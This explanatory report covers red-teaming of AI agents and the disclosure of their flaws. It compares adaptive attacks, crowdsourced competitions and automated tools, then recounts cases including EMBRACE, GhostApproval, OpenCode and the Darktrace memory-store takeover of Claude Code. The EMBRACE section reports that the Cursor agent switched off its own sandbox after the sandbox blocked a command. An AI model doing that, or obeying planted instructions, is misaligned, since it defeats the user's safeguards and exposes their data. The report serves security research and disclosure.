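The adaptive attacks were two search programs that made about 250 attempts on each of the 40 difficult tasks. The table gives the results for the more successful program.

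| Model | Before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

These are large improvements, and PIPETTE also outperformed a rival training method on the two models where one was available. On Qwen3.6-27B, for example, the rival method left 12 of 40 tasks vulnerable. However, the agent completed slightly fewer of its users' tasks under attack, 36 instead of 39.

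The attacker was fairly weak, though. It used a four-billion-parameter model to write the injections and beat an unprotected Llama-3.1-8B on only 7 of 40 tasks. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts and beat an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro every time. A larger budget might achieve more against PIPETTE too, as He and colleagues accept. They also ran only one round of attack and training, so they would have missed any new weakness that the training created.

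### What experts, crowds and machines find

Experts, crowds and machines mostly find different vulnerabilities. The experts in the case reports attacked whole products. EchoLeak relied on Aim Labs' discovery that a Microsoft Teams service would fetch any web address it received. Participants in Gray Swan's competition could not have found this, because each scenario set the target action in advance and they could change only the text that the model read. The competition tested models, and much of the software around them was simplified or simulated.

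Experts are slow, however, and rarely report how often they fail. Crowdsourced red-teaming records failed attempts too, so the 272,000 attempts can show that one model is more resistant than another, which individual case reports cannot. The crowdsourced attacks were also cheap, at less than five dollars of prize money per success.

The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity in the competition. The results may therefore reflect what a few dozen skilled people can do more than what an average member of the public could.

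Machines are best suited to repeated testing. A company can run Shade or PIPETTE on every new version of a model, but it can't ask 464 people to test each one. However, a machine that is rewarded for every success tends to repeat the same attacks, and may fail entirely against the most resistant models. Shade also learned many of its techniques from people.

Combining human and automated red-teaming, as Cato's researchers did for ReLeak, seems more promising than choosing one. People are still much better than machines at noticing that software around the model might be useful to an attacker. Once someone has noticed, machines can try hundreds of wordings.

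### Does anyone test a whole attack?

None of the large tests measures a complete multi-step attack. Each attempt in the competition ended after a single turn by the model, though the model could make several tool calls within that turn. Participants knew the target action, so they did not need to do reconnaissance. Nothing they planted could persist into another session or reach another user. Dziemian and colleagues list attacks over several turns as future work.

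Shade's injection test has the same limit, because Gray Swan gave each scenario a goal that the agent could achieve in one turn. PIPETTE's tests involve longer tasks but still end when the agent finishes one user's request. Of the seven stages that Brodt and colleagues describe, these tests cover initial access, privilege escalation and the final action. They don't measure persistence, command and control or lateral movement, which distinguish the most elaborate published attacks.

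Multiplying the published rates can't fill this gap, because the later stages have no published rates. The MemGhost experiment is a rare exception. It followed each attack from the planted memory to the agent's action in a later session, which shows that researchers can measure at least a short chain in a single test.

*GreyZone* (2026) tests automated red-teaming services on ten independently developed agent applications, with 46 attack scenarios. Separate programs check both the agent's reply and what happened inside the application. This is important for longer attacks, where an agent can give a harmless answer after saving something that causes damage later, or claim to have done something it didn't do.

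*GreyZone* so far presents two case studies with one service, Promptfoo, on the applications Letta Code and Clawith. In both, the attacks developed over several interactions with the application. The benchmark needs repeated runs and more services before a company can use it to decide which service to buy.

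## How flaws are reported, disputed and published

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell and when. For ordinary software, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it after the maker has had time to fix it. This works less well for language models, and companies often disagree with finders about whether a flaw exists.

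### The process for an ordinary bug

The reporting process went about as well as it can for a flaw in Ruflo, an open-source program for running groups of coding agents. Ruflo offered 233 tools, including one that ran commands, over a connection that was open to the network by default and required no password. Noma Security reported this on 30 June 2026. The maintainer, Reuven Cohen, triaged the report, deciding whether it was valid and how urgent it was, and released a fix within 24 hours. The flaw received an identifier, CVE-2026-59726, and the highest possible severity score. Cohen explained the flaw in his release notes.

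The identifier lets a company's scanners find old copies of the program. An advisory, the public notice about a flaw, can also tell people what to do besides updating. The Hacker News' *Ruflo MCP Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands and Poison AI Memory* (2026) lists several such steps, including replacing the keys stored in Ruflo and checking the agents' memory for planted entries. The update fixes the flaw but doesn't remove anything an attacker has already added to the system.

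An attacker could exploit Ruflo with a single request, without having to manipulate a model. The request either worked or didn't, so Cohen could easily confirm the report and test the fix.

### Where models don't fit

A report on an ordinary bug gives steps that reproduce it, but a prompt injection may work only some of the time. Suppose an injection works in 20% of runs, and that runs are independent. An engineer who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing five failures, and may close the report. Fixes are hard to verify for the same reason. If a new filter only cuts the rate to 5%, there is a 36% chance that all 20 trials of a retest will fail and the flaw will look fixed. A useful report therefore includes the number of failed attempts, and the model and settings the finder used.

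There may also be no faulty line of code to correct. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes how the security firm Darktrace used Claude Code as a remote-controlled intruder. The attacker must first break into a developer's computer and steal the Claude credentials stored there. The attacker then leaves written tasks in a memory store, a set of text files on Anthropic's platform meant for agents' notes. Claude Code reads each task, carries it out and writes back the result.

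In a test on a simulated company network, nine jobs were enough to find a working account and copy out a 1 GB file. All the traffic went to the address that Claude Code normally uses. Darktrace told Anthropic about this only as a courtesy, since every feature had worked as designed and there was "no vulnerability to disclose". Anthropic could still make the attack harder. For example, a standard API key gives access to memory stores, while another type of login doesn't. But whether to do so is a decision about what the product should allow, and a bug report is a poor way to argue about that.

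When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, as with Copilot, no old version remains to scan for and the vendor has little reason to publish anything. Microsoft said in 2024 that it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even if customers didn't need to take any action. The public record can still lag behind the fix. Infosecurity Magazine found that the CVE numbers for two of the three ReLeak flaws were "reserved" but had no public details.

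One flaw can affect products from many companies. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* traces a family of command-injection flaws to a single cause in Anthropic's development kits for MCP, which other developers had built into their own products. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*, up to 200,000 servers were at risk. Anthropic called the behaviour "expected" and declined to change the protocol, which left each developer to add protection separately.

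### EMBRACE: one kind of flaw, five responses

Many coding tools now include a browser so that the agent can preview a web page it is building or read documentation. An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile, so it doesn't let a page run commands or choose what the address bar shows, and it doesn't let a local file read other files. Forever Security, the firm that found the planted AGENTS.md file, tested whether the built-in browsers enforced these rules. On 29 October 2026 it published one failure in each of five products, under the name EMBRACE.

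In three of them, the attack began with a stranger's project. The developer asked the assistant to set it up, then clicked a link the assistant offered to a page in the project. The page could then read files anywhere on the computer. Claude Desktop and VS Code confined the page to the project's folder but didn't apply that limit to a background script the page could start. Codex had no such limit. On Forever's own machine, the page collected SSH keys and other credentials.

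The flaw in Cursor depended on the model. A web page showed a harmless-looking button with a command hidden behind it. The agent read the command and asked to run it, and the developer only had to press Enter to approve. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. The attack didn't work every time. A flaw in Copilot let a web page display GitHub's real sign-in address above a fake sign-in form.

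The responses, as Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports them, had little in common:

| Product | Response to Forever | State on 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | No reply to the report of 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | None needed, because the fix came before Forever had filed a report | Fixed on 13 October |
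| Claude Desktop | Anthropic declined the report of 23 July | No longer open |
| VS Code | Microsoft declined the report | Open |
| Codex | No reply from OpenAI to the report of 27 July | Open |

Neither Cursor nor OpenAI replied, and a finder couldn't have known from the silence that one of them was fixing the flaw. Finders don't learn much more from a refusal. Anthropic rejected Forever's report but accepted one that Noma Security filed the next day. Noma may have presented stronger evidence, or a different reviewer may have read its report.

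### What a user agrees to by trusting a folder

Anthropic and Microsoft both gave Workspace Trust, the prompt that asks a developer whether to trust a project's folder, as their reason for declining. The developer in Forever's attack had said yes to this prompt.

The argument has merit because software projects contain scripts that developers expect to run, so someone who trusts a malicious project has usually already given its author a way to run code. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* quotes a fuller version of the argument, made in reply to a related report. In that case, the malicious settings arrived later, through a proposed change to a project the user already trusted. According to the reply, the trust prompt isn't meant to protect against such changes. If a tool asked again after every change, users would see the prompt so often that they would soon stop reading it.

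Gal Weizman, who wrote up EMBRACE, says the tools are unusable in a folder the user doesn't trust, so everyone clicks "Trust" and the trust prompt gives "zero protection".

The wording of the prompts partly supports him. The security firm Adversa AI compared four coding tools that start helper programs named in a project's own files. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that all four offered "yes" as the default answer. Gemini CLI's prompt listed the helper programs by name, while Copilot's didn't mention them. Claude Code once warned that a project could run code this way, and it let users trust the folder with these programs turned off. Later versions dropped the warning and that choice, and asked only whether the user had created the project or trusted it.

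According to Anthropic's documentation, MCP servers listed in a project have a separate approval prompt. In Adversa's attack, however, a second file in the same project approved the MCP server in advance. When Claude Code runs on an automated build server, the trust prompt never appears because no one is there to answer it.

The argument that the user consented looks weakest for a flaw called GhostApproval. Wiz, another security firm, found that attackers could exploit six coding tools using symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. The user approves an edit to what looks like a minor project file, and the tool changes a sensitive file elsewhere. According to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*, Claude Code's reasoning identified the real target, but the approval prompt showed only the harmless-looking file. Anthropic rejected the report because the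 user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated the same flaw as high or critical and fixed it. Claude Code now follows such links to the real file, and Anthropic added a warning around the time Wiz published.

In that case the user approved one edit and got another, so the approval seems to have meant little. EMBRACE is less clear. But Claude Desktop and VS Code were designed to keep local pages inside the project folder, even for trusted projects, and Forever got around that limit. A way around a deliberate limit is normally a bug, whatever the user has agreed to.

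### OpenCode's unannounced fix

OpenCode is an open-source coding agent made by the company Anomaly. When a developer signs in to an MCP server, the server supplies the web address of the sign-in page. On Windows, OpenCode inserted this address into a command without ensuring that all of it would be treated as data. A malicious server could therefore send an address that contained a command, and the developer's computer would run it. This is the same kind of mistake as SQL injection, and it doesn't involve the language model.

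The record is unusually complete:

* **29 August 2026:** Pillar Security reports the flaw privately.
* **28 September:** Anomaly fixes it in version 1.18.33. The change describes itself as a tidying-up of the code that opens the browser, and the release notes don't mention security.
* **19 October:** Pillar publishes the flaw and proposes a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

Anomaly also acknowledged the report after about a month, but told Pillar that malicious MCP servers were outside its threat model. It published no advisory and requested no CVE, even after Pillar asked it to reconsider. Scanners therefore won't flag the vulnerable versions, as Pillar complained in Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

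Anomaly had already stated its position on OpenCode's *Security* page, which says that the servers a user chooses to connect are outside the program's "trust boundary". The page also warns that OpenCode's permission prompts exist to keep users informed and don't isolate the agent, and it recommends a container or a virtual machine for anyone who needs isolation. This is a reasonable policy for a small company, which can't vouch for every server its users might connect. Even Anthropic says that it doesn't security-audit any MCP server.

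Pillar argues that a server may be harmless when the developer adds it and become hostile later, if someone takes it over or its web domain changes hands. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) also points to a precedent, a program called mcp-remote that had almost the same flaw in July 2025. That flaw received a CVE.

Pillar has the better argument. Anomaly's policy makes sense for what a server does with the powers a user has given it, such as returning false data. But a developer who signs in to a server hasn't agreed to let it run commands on their computer, and the error that allowed this was in OpenCode and a package it used. The package's developers had already fixed the problem in a newer version, which OpenCode hadn't adopted. Even if Anomaly was right about its threat model, it could have told users that the update was important.

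The proposed score may be too high, though. Under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, which Pillar may have used, a flaw can't score above 9.6 if the victim has to do something first. Here the developer has to start the sign-in, and having the malicious server in the configuration isn't enough.

Anomaly has published advisories for several other flaws in 2026, including one in January for a server that OpenCode started automatically and that let any website run commands on the computer. GitHub's *OpenCode's Unauthenticated HTTP Server Allows Arbitrary Command Execution* (2026) notes that an email report of 17 November 2025 got no response. The advisory appeared eight weeks after that email.

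Vladimir Panteleev, who found the January flaw, says that Anomaly patched it quietly. In Security.NL's *Lek in OpenCode laat websites willekeurige code op systeem gebruikers uitvoeren*, he adds that the first fix only restricted which websites could reach the server. OpenCode kept starting the server without telling the user until a later version turned it off by default. Outsiders are more likely to catch a partial fix if they know about the flaw.

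### What can get a CVE

Both sides of the OpenCode dispute can cite the CVE programme's general rules, which since 2024 have defined a vulnerability partly as behaviour that violates "an explicit or implicit security policy". Anomaly can point to its explicit policy on servers, and Pillar can reply that every program has an implicit policy against running a stranger's commands. If a vendor refuses a CVE, the finder can ask another organisation that assigns them, such as MITRE.

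A CVE describes a flaw in a particular product. EchoLeak could have one because it was a way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, but a CVE can't cover the general tendency of language models to follow planted text. When several products share a flaw, each may need its own CVE. GhostApproval has one for Amazon Q Developer and another for Cursor. A product can also have the same flaw without having a CVE, as with Claude Code, where the report was rejected.

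### Bounties and legal protection

Many companies run bug bounty programs, which pay people for reporting flaws, and the programs' rules influence what people look for. The main AI companies have generally treated a prompt injection that harms another user as a security flaw, and a jailbreak as a different kind of problem.

Google's bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, offered up to $20,000 before bonuses for attacks such as getting an assistant to leak a victim's data or take actions in the victim's account. It excluded jailbreaks and asked people to report them through the product's feedback form. Microsoft's bounty for Copilot paid up to $30,000 in 2025. OpenAI's main bounty excluded jailbreaks when it opened in 2023. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its top payment for exceptional security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000.

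Some companies pay for jailbreaks through separate programmes with narrow goals. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of dangerous questions, for example about biological weapons. Companies often revise the terms of these programmes, so a finder needs to check them before starting work.

The distinction is sensible because jailbreaks often have no third-party victim, but it can leave gaps. A planted memory that makes an assistant give bad advice harms someone other than the attacker, yet it steals nothing and takes no visible action, so a reviewer could easily classify it as a wrong answer. OpenAI's first response to SpAIware was similar.

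A bounty also doesn't automatically protect the finder from being sued or losing their account. For that, the company has to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who test its products in good faith and follow its rules. Such promises usually cover only the research that the company's policy allows, so someone who studies an excluded type of flaw may get neither money nor protection.

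In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader system, with a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect the people who report them, and shared arrangements for passing a report to every company affected. The cases of 2026 show little sign of such shared arrangements. Wiz's report on GhostApproval had to reach six vendors. Air found Plugin4Shell in May and told each of the four makers itself in June, and Help Net Security described the response as uneven.

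Researchers without clear legal protection may publish less about the flaws they find. In July 2026, Rein Security described an attack on a large retailer's shopping assistant but withheld the retailer's name "for legal reasons". Rein had reported the flaws on 13 March, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* reports that they were still unfixed when the article appeared on 16 July, 125 days later. Without the retailer's name, shoppers don't know which assistant to avoid, and other researchers can't check whether the attack works.

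### Publishing the details or holding them back

The case for withholding details is stronger for prompt injections than for most bugs, because an attacker may need only an email account to reuse a published one. Many injections also work on more than one model, as Gray Swan's competition showed, so a published attack may still work on other models after the original target is fixed.

Still, secrecy often fails to keep information from attackers. OpenCode's code is public, so from 28 September anyone could compare the new version with the old one and work out what had changed. Most users had no reason to do this, so for the three weeks before Pillar published, Anomaly's silence probably hid the flaw from them much better than from a competent attacker.

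Publishing EMBRACE was a harder decision for Forever, because Codex and VS Code had no fix yet. Forever had waited 94 days for OpenAI, slightly longer than the 90 days finders commonly allow. Its technical write-up helps attackers, but it also contains the pattern companies need to search their trusted projects for malicious pages. If Forever had stayed silent, developers would have kept clicking links they had no reason to distrust.

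Someone who finds a flaw can often publish what defenders need without publishing a working attack. Ruflo's operators needed to know which versions were vulnerable, which network ports to close and what to check afterwards. They didn't need the exact request that took over the program, which The Hacker News printed in full. Printing it saved attackers a little time in targeting operators who hadn't updated. There were probably many of them, since Ruflo had more than 66,500 GitHub stars.

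Vendors need the full attack in private because they can't test a fix without it. Other researchers eventually need it too, or nobody outside the company can check the fix. Publishing the mechanism immediately and the working attack text some weeks after the patch would meet most of these needs. This works less well for an injection that would work on other products after small changes. In that case, the finder may do better to publish only success rates and a description of the technique.

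### Who gains from a named flaw

Companies with something to sell found most of the flaws in these cases. KIberblick's *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026) points out that Forever sells monitoring for AI agents, so its report on EMBRACE is also advertising. KIberblick adds that Forever documented the technical details well enough for readers to follow them, which is the best reason to trust the report anyway. Rein used the case of its unnamed retailer to argue that filters on a model's input and output are inadequate, but gave readers much less information to judge it by.

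Reports of flaws get more publicity when they feature large numbers or long chains of attack steps. Rein counts five stages, but one of them is finding Google Maps keys in the app's own network traffic, which doesn't seem to depend on the other four. Air built a plug-in to show that a harmless-looking one could become popular before turning malicious, and it spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. The experiment is impressive evidence of how plug-ins spread, but it also put a research team's code on thousands of machines, whose owners may not have known they were taking part.

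Vendors have the opposite incentive. A company that declines a report pays no bounty, issues no CVE and avoids a headline about a critical flaw. It has usually also written the threat model it uses to justify declining. When a flaw affects several companies, their security teams judge the same evidence, which is a partial check on both sides. Three vendors rated GhostApproval as high or critical and fixed it, so Wiz's commercial interest no longer seems a good reason to doubt the flaw, and Anthropic needs a better reason for its refusal than the user's consent.
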